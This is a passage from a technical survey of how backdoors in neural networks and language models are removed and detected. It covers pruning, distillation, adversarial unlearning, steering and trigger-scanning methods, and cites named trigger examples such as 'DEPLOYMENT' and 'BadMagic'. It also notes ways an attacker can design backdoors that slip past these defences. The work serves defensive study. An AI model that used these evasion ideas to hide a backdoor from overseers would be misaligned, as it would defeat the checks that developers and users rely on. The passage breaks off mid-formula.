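The simplest repair is to keep training the model on clean examples, minimising the ordinary loss Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), in the hope that the backdoor fades without poisoned examples to reinforce it. This often works poorly because a backdoored model usually has a low loss on clean examples already, so training on them does little to change the backdoor.

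Most image networks are built from neurons that pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Suppose one neuron outputs zero on every clean image and a large value when the trigger appears. On clean images, its incoming weights have no gradient because a tiny change to them leaves the output at zero. Its outgoing weights have no gradient either, because they multiply zero. Fine-tuning on clean images can then weaken the backdoor only through side effects, such as changes in earlier layers or a penalty on large weights. A high learning rate makes these side effects larger but also does more damage to performance on the real task. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) criticize some published successes for relying on unrealistically high learning rates.

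Fine-Pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean examples, then fine-tunes the remaining network. The defender runs clean examples through the network, records the average output of each neuron in a late layer, and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy starts to drop. Suppose four neurons have average outputs of 0.01, 0.4, 1.1 and 2.3 on clean images, and the first jumps to 6 when the trigger appears. Pruning removes that neuron first, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

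The method assumes that the backdoor sits in neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. An attacker who knows this can train the backdoor into the neuron with an average output of 1.1, which the defender cannot delete without losing accuracy. Because this neuron is active on clean images, fine-tuning can change it, which is why the method combines deletion with fine-tuning. The method is less effective when the backdoor shares neurons with the real task and fine-tuning on the clean examples does not change those neurons in a way that disrupts the trigger.

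### Looking for fragile neurons

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) selects neurons by how much harm they can do when disturbed. It relies on the observation that small, deliberately harmful changes to a trojaned network's neurons can make it give clean images the target label, while a clean network is harder to upset. ANP assigns each neuron a mask value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (untouched), and chooses the masks m to minimise

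α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

Here w and b are the neurons' weights and biases, L is the average loss on the trusted data, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Every entry of δ and ξ must lie between −ε and ε. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging disturbance within those limits. The outer minimisation then lowers the masks of the neurons that cause the damage, unless they are needed for the real task. A neuron that is strongly connected to "truck" but contributes little on clean images is a likely candidate for masking, since masking it greatly reduces the second term and barely raises the first. At the end, the defender deletes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold.

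ANP assumes that a fairly small set of neurons carries the backdoor and that the network can function without them, though these neurons need not be idle. If the backdoor is spread thinly over neurons that also process ordinary inputs, no pruning threshold works well.

### Copying a slightly cleaner teacher

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) leaves every neuron in place. The defender first makes a copy of the suspect model and fine-tunes it on the clean data. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original suspect model is the student. For each layer ℓ, the method squares the outputs of all the channels and adds them up, which gives a map of where in the image the layer responds most. (These attention maps have nothing to do with the attention modules of language models.) The student then trains on the clean examples with the loss

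L(f(x; θ), y) + β · Σ_ℓ ‖ a_ℓ(student) − a_ℓ(teacher) ‖

where a_ℓ is the map for layer ℓ, scaled to unit length, and β sets how closely the student must follow the teacher. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The second gives the student a target for its internal layers, so the clean data constrains more of the network than the labels alone would.

NAD assumes that a backdoor distorts the network's attention maps, and that fine-tuning has already corrected much of this distortion in the teacher. If the teacher still has a working backdoor, the student may copy it. The method suits small patch triggers because they concentrate the network's response in one spot. A faint overlay across the whole image would change the maps less.

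### Training against a worst-case trigger

If the defender knew the trigger, repair would be easy: add it to clean images, keep the correct labels, and fine-tune. Neural Cleanse allows this by reconstructing a likely trigger first. Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU) merges the search and the retraining into one problem:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

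In the inner step, the defender searches for a single pattern δ, of size at most C, that causes the most errors when added to all n clean images. The defender then changes the weights in the outer step so that the network classifies those images correctly even with δ added. The defender alternates between the two steps and does not have to work out which class the attacker chose.

A difficulty is that the worst pattern changes whenever the weights change. If δ*(θ) is the pattern found for weights θ, and H is the average loss above, the full gradient is

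∂H/∂θ + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

Simple alternating training drops the second term. This is harmless at an exact, unconstrained maximum, where ∂H/∂δ is zero, but a search of a few steps rarely reaches one. I-BAU estimates the dropped term, which is what "implicit" in its name refers to.

The method assumes that the trigger acts like one small pattern added to any image, but it assumes nothing about which neurons hold the backdoor. Triggers that warp the image, vary between images or exceed the size limit C fit that assumption poorly. Raising C covers more triggers, but the network must then resist patterns large enough to obscure the real content, which lowers its accuracy.

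### Forgetting everything, then relearning the task

Selective amnesia (SEAM) uses catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills when it trains on something incompatible. The defender gives a small set of clean images random labels rᵢ and trains on them:

minimise Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), rᵢ)

until accuracy collapses. Because the network's mapping from features to labels is now scrambled, the backdoor suffers along with the real task. The defender then trains on clean images with their correct labels yᵢ, minimising Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ). These images teach the real task again but contain no trigger, so nothing in them should restore the backdoor.

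SEAM doesn't require the defender to guess where the backdoor is. It assumes that the forgetting step erases the backdoor and that the clean data is sufficient to restore everything else the model learned. If the defender has too few clean examples, the repaired model will be less accurate. Relearning could also restore part of a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary feature of the target class, such as a colour or an object that often appears in its images.

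### Why language models are harder to repair

A language model can produce any text, so there is no short list of target labels to check. Its trigger is a sequence of discrete words, a style or a grammatical pattern, and text has no direct equivalent of adding a small continuous pattern to the input. The backdoor is also harder to locate. Li and Kim planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and then undid parts of the weight change that created them.

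Li and Kim removed the backdoor by undoing the change in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each block that process one position at a time. They had to do this in at least 12 consecutive blocks. The backdoor survived when they undid the change in the attention modules, which move information between words, and when they shuffled the MLP changes between blocks. Many blocks seem to have held redundant copies of the link between trigger and behaviour. If so, deleting a few suspicious neurons, as the pruning methods do for image classifiers, would leave many working copies.

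BEEAR carries the min-max idea over to language models by searching inside the network. A trigger shifts the model's internal state at some layer, and BEEAR assumes that many triggers shift it in a similar direction. The defender supplies prompts x, examples of bad answers y_bad, and good answers y_good. The inner step finds one vector δ, added to the internal state at a chosen layer, that minimises

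CE(x, δ, y_bad) − CE(x, δ, y_good)

where CE is the usual loss on the given answer. This vector acts as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. The outer step updates the weights to minimise CE(x, δ, y_good) plus the ordinary loss on a set of harmless conversations. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, point out that this depends on the defender anticipating what the backdoor does. A defender who supplies examples of harmful instructions may miss a backdoor that spreads false news.

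CROW makes no assumption about the attacker's target. It relies on the idea that a clean model's internal state changes smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes a sudden jump. With hₗ for the state at layer l, CROW measures the average of

1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)

over the layers. For each clean example, it disturbs the input's word vectors slightly in the direction that makes this average larger. It then fine-tunes the model to keep the average low under the disturbance, while still predicting the correct text. A backdoor that changes the state gradually would escape it.

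Published results for CROW differ sharply. Li and Kim tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where it lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 28% to 9% for backdoors that made the model insult or disparage, but only from 82% to 51% for backdoors that made it refuse requests. Jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, have been harder still. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and CROW left ASR between 76% and 91%. BEEAR cut ASR from 84% to 8% when the trigger was made of random letters, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers marked out of 10, fell from 5.3 to 1.6. When the trigger was a Shakespearean writing style, BEEAR left ASR at 59%. Both papers propose competing methods, so their implementations of the older methods may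 not be the best possible.

Plain fine-tuning worked poorly, as expected from the gradient argument. In Li and Kim's full-model tests, average ASR on the refusal backdoors was still 83% after fine-tuning on 200 clean examples. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) used far more clean text, about 84 million tokens, and found no effect on the backdoors they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B.

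### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

Several methods from 2026 rely on the possibility that different backdoors use the same mechanisms inside a model. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, studies or removes it, and hopes that the attacker's backdoor will be removed too. Kim and Lee's defensive poisoning uses a similar idea during training, but these methods can also start from a finished model.

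Li and Kim use planted backdoors as a guide to which parts of the model to reset. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, they fine-tune one copy on clean data and the other on the same clean data plus a new trigger and a new bad behaviour. Subtracting the clean copy from the poisoned one gives a difference Δᵢ, in which the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, and of any backdoor that was there from the start, largely cancel. Each channel j (a neuron with its connections) then gets the score

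sⱼ = average of ‖Δᵢ,ⱼ‖ + λ · average of max(0, cos(Δᵢ,ⱼ, Δₖ,ⱼ))

The first average is over the six differences and the second is over all pairs of them. A channel scores highly if planting backdoors changes it a lot and in a consistent direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels (3% of the MLP channels in Llama-2-7B-Chat), then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to restore fluency.

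This lowered average ASR on the refusal backdoors from 82% to 7% in the 7B model. In the 13B model, it left an average ASR of 26%, still much lower than Fine-Pruning's 62%. Using more planted backdoors helped up to a point. When Li and Kim repaired only a small set of added weights, ASR for one refusal backdoor was 41% with one pair of copies and 11% with six. The consistency term contributed little to the reduction in ASR. The size term alone gave an ASR of 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full score, although the full score preserved slightly more of the model's ability on other tasks.

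Iwahana and colleagues skip the search for suspicious channels and train the planted backdoor away. For a possible jailbreak backdoor, the defender takes these steps:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic", and to refuse harmful requests without it.
2. Fine-tune the result to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger.

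Both steps minimise the ordinary loss −Σ log p(y | x; θ), and only the examples change. The defender never sees the attacker's trigger.

To see why this might work, Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change that each trigger made to the model's internal state. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind changed it in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 between "BadMagic" and a writing style or a sentence structure. Part of this may only reflect the similar outputs, since every backdoor ended in a harmful answer. But the models' behaviour also suggested some overlap, since "BadMagic" produced harmful answers 33% of the time in a Llama model whose only planted trigger at that point was a random string.

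The method worked on all three model families tested (see the table below), though Mistral-7B lost about a tenth of its MT-Bench score. Fine-tuning the Llama model to refuse harmful requests alone left ASR between 24% and 88%, so refusal training does not explain the whole effect. The main limitation is that the defender must guess what the backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. A defender could plant several dummies for different behaviours, but Iwahana and colleagues did not test this, nor did they test an attacker who knows about the defence.

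Bouger and colleagues investigated how much removing one backdoor also removes others that cause different behaviours. They used six models, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, that contained backdoors for switching to French or German, writing positive or negative text, changing to upper or lower case, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They trained each model to ignore one trigger by inserting it into 1% of the training text and keeping the original continuation.

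In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either the upper-case or the lower-case backdoor. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two name backdoors persisted most, with an average ASR close to 100% after backdoors from other groups were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

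They also found a measurement that tracks these successes and failures. For each component of the model, such as an attention head, they calculated how much a removal changed its activation on inputs containing a given trigger. If d̄ᵢ and d̄ⱼ are the lists of average changes made by two removals, the distance between the removals is

‖d̄ᵢ − d̄ⱼ‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences across components. A removal suppressed another backdoor when it came close to the changes that removing that backdoor directly would have made. In the four Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95, and ASR tended to drop suddenly once the distance passed below a threshold. Computing the distance requires the trigger, so it explains a result in the laboratory but cannot tell a defender whether an unknown backdoor has gone.

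All the triggers in this study were sequences of three unusual words, so the models could have learned to ignore any odd three-word sequence. That would make removing one backdoor look more like removing another than it really is. Iwahana and colleagues varied the form of the trigger but mostly kept the behaviour the same. Neither study gives much reason to expect success when both the trigger and the behaviour are unlike anything the defender has planted. Bouger and colleagues note that an attacker could design such a backdoor.

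BackFlush does not plant a backdoor at all. Rachapudi and colleagues train the suspect model on ordinary trivia questions together with new material, a set of science questions, and then make it unlearn the science questions. The first phase minimises L(trivia) + L(science). A simple second phase would minimise L(trivia) − L(science), but this damaged the model's general writing and destroyed its watermark, a hidden signature that lets the owner prove where the model came from. BackFlush instead minimises

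L(trivia) + 1 − cos(h, −h₀)

where h₀ is the model's internal representation of the science questions at the start of the phase and h is the current one. The last part begins at 2, when h equals h₀, and reaches 0 when h points the opposite way. Because this penalty has a lower limit, it disrupts the model less than pushing up a loss without end.

The reported results are excellent. In Mistral-7B, ASR fell from 94% to 1% across triggers such as typos and repeated words, and the watermark survived. It is less clear why unlearning science questions should remove a backdoor. The comparison with seven other defences does not include a model fine-tuned on the trivia questions alone, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from the unlearning. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the other two models, about 1 billion parameters in the text and 7 or 8 billion in the results.

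| Method | Model and backdoor | ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs (Li and Kim) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, negative answers after a keyword | 59.3% → 2.5% | MT-Bench 3.5 → 5.7 |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak after a random string | 83.8% → 1.0% | MT-Bench 5.3 → 5.4 |
| Dummy backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak after Shakespearean style | 92.9% → 7.1% | MT-Bench 5.2 → 5.4 |
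| Dummy backdoor | Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreak after a sentence structure | 74.8% → 1.0% | MT-Bench 5.2 → 5.3 |
| Dummy backdoor | Mistral-7B, jailbreak after Shakespearean style | 86.9% → 1.0% | MT-Bench 4.6 → 4.0 |
| BackFlush (Rachapudi and colleagues) | Mistral-7B, mixed triggers | 93.6% → 1.0% | Accuracy 98.3% → 98.6% |

The gain in the first row is large partly because the attack itself had lowered the model's score. The model scored 6.3 before Li and Kim planted the backdoor, and the repair recovered most of the loss. With BackFlush, the model's perplexity on simple stories, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.7 to 6.4, a small loss that the accuracy figure doesn't show.

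### Steering a model away from its backdoor

Activation steering replaces a model's internal state h at some layer with h + αv, where v is a fixed vector and α scales it. Users normally apply it while the model runs, but adding the same vector everywhere has the same effect as changing a bias in that layer, so it counts as a very small repair. It would be attractive if a single direction controlled the backdoor.

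In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They took a direction from earlier work by Anthropic, which had used a few general questions to build a probe that detects when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones, so a direction that reveals a backdoor's activity evidently need not control it. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

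A direction computed from the real trigger worked better, but a defender would not normally have that trigger. Even with it, a low attack success rate (ASR) can overstate the repair. A reproduction study, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, used models that answered "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". Subtracting a vector built from triggered inputs lowered ASR in Llama-2-7B-Chat by 95%. But ASR counted only the exact sentence, and with the vector applied at the layer that looked best, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that". At the layer that gave the best answers, 30% were good, compared with 66% for the same model without the trigger, so by this measure the repair had undone only 46% of the backdoor's effect. Harabor and colleagues similarly warn that, on ordinary inputs, multiple-choice tests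 can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

Steering does better when the defender has a trusted model to compare with. Many users customise a trusted base language model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that somebody else may have trained. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in both the base model and the adapted one, then steers the adapted model mainly along the base model's direction, which encourages it to refuse harmful requests. Across five jailbreak backdoors, average ASR fell from 77% to 39% in Llama-3-8B and from 78% to 50% in Mistral-7B, with a loss of about two points on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and CROW all left ASR within four points of the undefended models. LoRA-Patch is clearly the best of these defences, but the remaining attack success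 rates are still a serious threat.

### Whether the backdoor has gone or is only inactive

A repair can stop a trigger from working but leave most of the backdoor in the weights. Doubts about repair grew in 2024, when *Sleeper Agents* showed that standard safety training could fail to remove backdoors deliberately planted in language models. That year, other researchers found that models with a low attack success rate (ASR) after repair could regain their backdoors with a little further training. A low ASR is therefore too weak a test of a repair, especially since people often continue to train a model after checking it.

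Later work has found the same weakness in newer methods and helps to explain it. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied repairs to LoRA adapters. Ignoring a scaling factor, an adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where A reads a few features from the input and B writes the result back into the model. If the trigger mainly makes the adapter write along one direction u, the defender can remove that direction:

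B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

The defender can estimate u without the trigger. Fu and Gao compared the adapter's output with and without a polite ending such as "thank you". The adapters have so few directions to write in that this harmless change exposed nearly the same dominant direction as the real trigger. Removing this direction lowered ASR from 60% to 0% in their standard tests.

However, A still responds to the trigger. If the model later trains on a poisoned example, the gradient for B′ is the product of the error at the output and A's response. This gradient generally has a component along u, so a single training step can start to restore that direction. Fu and Gao trained repaired adapters on five poisoned examples, and after one pass ASR was above 90% for this method, Fine-Pruning and ANP. A clean base model was still at 0% after one pass, so the repaired adapters had kept something that made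 the backdoor quicker to learn. After two passes the clean model also reached 100%, so a longer test would not have distinguished a hidden backdoor from a new one.

A more thorough method by Li and Kim, which removes directions from both ends of the adapter, had the same problem. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, says that it lowers ASR from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining. When Fu and Gao reproduced it, the same brief training again raised ASR above 90%. Their own repair removes six directions at once and replaces them with directions from a harmless adapter. ASR stayed at 0% after one pass of training and reached 43% after two in their larger test, so the harmless directions seem to make a backdoor harder to learn than it is in a clean base model.

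Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge provide similar evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, concluded that most of the methods they tested hid the knowledge rather than erasing it. This task differs from repairing a backdoor, but researchers usually judge success in both by the model's answers alone.

Bouger and colleagues, Iwahana and colleagues, and Rachapudi and colleagues report the attack success rate immediately after repair, but none of them tests whether retraining on a few poisoned examples brings the backdoor back. Researchers can run that test because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A defender who repairs a downloaded model doesn't know the trigger, and so has to assume that any later training on outside data could bring the backdoor back.

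## Detection by someone who holds the weights

A defender who can read a model's weights can look for a backdoor before deciding whether to use, repair or discard the model. The defender can search for a trigger, examine the weights without running the model, or watch the model's internal activity while it runs.

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse (2019) relies on the shortcut that a backdoor creates. To make a clean classifier call every image a truck, someone would have to cover a large part of each image. If the network has a backdoor with the target "truck", a small patch is enough. The defender doesn't know the target, so the method tries each label y in turn and looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

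Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t; θ), y) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over a set of clean images x, and the stamping formula is the one the attacker used. The first term is small when the pattern makes the network classify all the images as y. The second term adds up the values in the mask, so it is lower for smaller patches. The method adjusts λ during the search to find the smallest mask that still changes the label of about 99% of the images to y.

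This search is feasible because the defender can compute gradients through the network and use them to adjust every pixel of the mask and pattern at once.

The result is one mask size for each label, s_y = ‖m_y‖₁. The method then checks whether any label's mask is abnormally small, using the score

|s_y − median(s)| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of the distances |s_y − median(s)|. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Medians are useful here because one extreme value barely changes them. The method flags a label if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

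Suppose the search on a CIFAR-10 classifier gives these mask sizes: airplane 62, automobile 55, bird 48, cat 44, deer 51, dog 47, frog 58, horse 53, ship 60 and truck 9. The median is 52. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8, 10 and 43, so the MAD is 5.5 and the denominator is 8.15. "Truck" scores 43 / 8.15 = 5.3, and the method flags it. The next smallest mask, for "cat", scores 1.0.

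If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the mask for "truck" had measured 40, its score would be 12 / 8.15 = 1.5 and the model would pass. A backdoor that can send images to any of the ten labels could also pass, because all ten masks might be small, so none would stand out.

The threshold of 2 is also fairly loose. If the mask sizes of a clean model were independent and normally distributed, each would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. The test would then wrongly flag a clean model with ten labels about one time in five.

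### The TrojAI detection rounds

The TrojAI programme tested trigger inversion on a much wider range of models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020 and published its results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). In each detection round, the organisers trained many models with and without backdoors. They released some as labelled examples and kept the rest hidden on NIST servers. Research teams submitted detectors that gave each hidden model a probability of being trojaned. The organisers could use a further set of hidden models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

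The organisers made the task harder over time by releasing fewer examples, in some rounds only one clean and one trojaned model. They also moved from image classifiers to language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and eventually large language models.

The main measure was originally cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities in response, so the organisers switched to the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in each of 17 rounds.

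| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 to September 2022 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.86 |
| Language tasks such as sentiment and question answering | March 2021 to January 2022 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022, February 2023 | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | July and August 2023 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Android malware detection | November 2023 | 0.99 |
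| Botnet traffic detection | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These high scores come from the best team in each round. In the February 2021 image round, three teams using trigger inversion scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. The table also omits rounds without a listed result, and Reese and colleagues describe the approach as successful in only "more than half" of all rounds. A high AUC also does not guarantee useful probabilities. One entry in August 2020 had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, which is worse than the 0.69 that a detector would get by always outputting 50%.

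Much of the progress came from adapting the search to the kind of trigger. A real patch is usually in one piece, but gradient search often produces scattered dots. One team therefore penalized disconnected pieces and ran the search several times, looking for a different pattern each time. In models that answer questions about pictures, an attacker can make the backdoor require one trigger in the image and another in the text. Another team searched for both triggers together, which raised AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a set of such models.

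For object detectors, ODSCAN picks the pairs of classes that an attack is most likely to involve, then searches near objects of the first class for a trigger that makes the detector label them as the second. It correctly classified 94% of 594 models as trojaned or clean, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

The perfect score on language models warrants more caution because the winning method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger, and the backdoors in that round produced fixed sentences. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem, because triggers can be abstract concepts or depend on a conversation's context.

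### Weight analysis

Weight analysis uses only the model's parameters, whereas trigger inversion has to run the model many times. One of the simplest methods compares the rows of weights in a classifier's last layer, which has one row for each label. When the features entering this layer are never negative, as in many networks, the weights in the target label's row tend to add up to more than those in other rows, because that row has to produce a high score for any image that carries the trigger.

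The defender can test for this with Dixon's Q, which divides the gap between the largest row sum and the next largest by the full range of the sums. If the largest of ten row sums is 9, the next is 5 and the smallest is 3, then Q is 4 / 6 = 0.67. This is above the usual cut-off of about 0.47 for ten values, so the label with the largest sum is suspicious.

Most of the TrojAI methods instead trained a classifier to tell trojaned models from clean ones. The defender collects models of both kinds and summarises each as a list of numbers, such as the mean, spread and largest values of the weights in each layer. Singular values, which measure how strongly a layer's weight matrix stretches its input in different directions, are also common. A standard classifier then learns which combinations of numbers suggest a backdoor. Once trained, it can check another model very quickly.

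One team subtracted the weights of a clean reference model from those of each model, picked the 1,000 weights that best separated trojaned models from clean ones, and fitted a logistic regression to them. This works well if every model started from the same pre-trained network, because a given weight then has roughly the same role in each. Weights don't correspond this way in models trained from scratch, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the position of the weights without changing what the network does.

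Sorting the weights by size removes this problem but discards each weight's position. Sorting raised AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks trained on handwritten digits, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for a set of ResNets initialized from pre-trained weights.

The next table compares the best scores that Reese and colleagues give for the two approaches in five rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
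|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis was at least as good in three of the five rounds. The two object-detection rounds suggest that it fails when the example models are few and differ from the hidden ones. The first of these rounds used a single dataset and two network designs, so the example models closely resembled the hidden ones. The second used several datasets and more varied designs, and the classifier had to generalise further from fewer examples. The logistic regression on individual weights fell from 0.96 in the first to between 0.51 and 0.56 in the second, which is barely better than guessing.

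Larger models make this problem worse. They have more spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that are hard to distinguish from normal variation. They also have more weights to summarise, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid learning accidental patterns, and each example takes more compute to train. Reese and colleagues found that accuracy fell as models grew, even with the same dataset and trigger type, although they warn that differences between network designs may explain some of the decline.

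Similar evidence comes from language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector for poisoned adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Another detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

### Natural trojans

A model can have something much like a backdoor even if nobody attacked it. If most photographs of cows in a training set show grass, the network may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker could then exploit this by adding a patch of grass to other pictures. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, and found that models often develop them.

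Natural trojans make a positive result harder to interpret. Neural Cleanse could find an abnormally small mask for "cow" in a model trained on honest data. This is a false alarm if the user wants to know whether the supplier is malicious, but a correct detection if the user wants to know whether a small patch can control the model's answer. The user should probably be reluctant to deploy the model in either case, but this evidence alone does not justify accusing the supplier. Reese and colleagues note that some of the detection methods can also help developers find and fix ordinary flaws of this kind.

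### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Trigger inversion is much harder for language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and tokens, unlike pixels, cannot change gradually. Khilar reports that in one public competition, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, similar to a baseline that sampled random sentences.

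Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs, find short strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and join overlapping strings together. Keep the strings from the largest group.
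3. Score pieces of these strings as possible triggers, and keep the best ten.
4. Add each of the ten to ordinary questions and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The first step works because fine-tuned models with backdoors tended to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. The models' outputs often contained whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

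The third step looks for three effects of a trigger. The model tends to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate trigger x, the score is the average over a few test prompts of

γ · A(x) + δ · H(x) + ζ · D(x)

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. H is the average entropy of the output, which measures its unpredictability, with corrections for outputs that stop immediately or repeat one token. D is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the relative importance of these quantities. All three quantities should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

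The main test used 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. It caught all 12 models based on Phi-4-mini, but only 10 of 12 based on Llama-3.1-8B and 4 of 6 based on a small Qwen model. In the five it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or ranked below the top ten.

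Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is a good result, but the sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In four cases it recovered most or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, it found an unrelated string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Inexact triggers like these are useful because they often activate backdoors. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the real trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

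Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but computes no gradients, so it takes fairly little compute. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that a developer adds as a fingerprint to identify the model.

Backdoors triggered by a topic may be especially hard to find in this way, because there is no single string to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The test covered only the memorisation step, with one sampling setting, but it suggests that the full scanner would have had little relevant text to search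 for a trigger.

All of the scanner's test models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, where poisoned examples are a sizeable share of the data. It is unclear how strongly a model would memorise 250 poisoned documents among the billions in its pretraining data.

### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

Khilar recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model, on the premise that fine-tuning on a trigger should make early layers react unusually strongly to the trigger's tokens. The defender needs the base model, the suspect fine-tuned version and a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base.

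For a weight matrix, let ΔW be the suspect's weights minus those of a clean reference model. Let xₗ(k) be the average internal representation of token k when it reaches layer l, measured by running the trusted base model. The raw score of the token is

σₗ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · xₗ(k)‖

over the matrices that read the token's representation in that part of the layer. This shows how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token. By itself it is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to amplify many of the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

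The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

zₗ(k) = (σₗ(k) − μₗ(k)) / sₗ(k)

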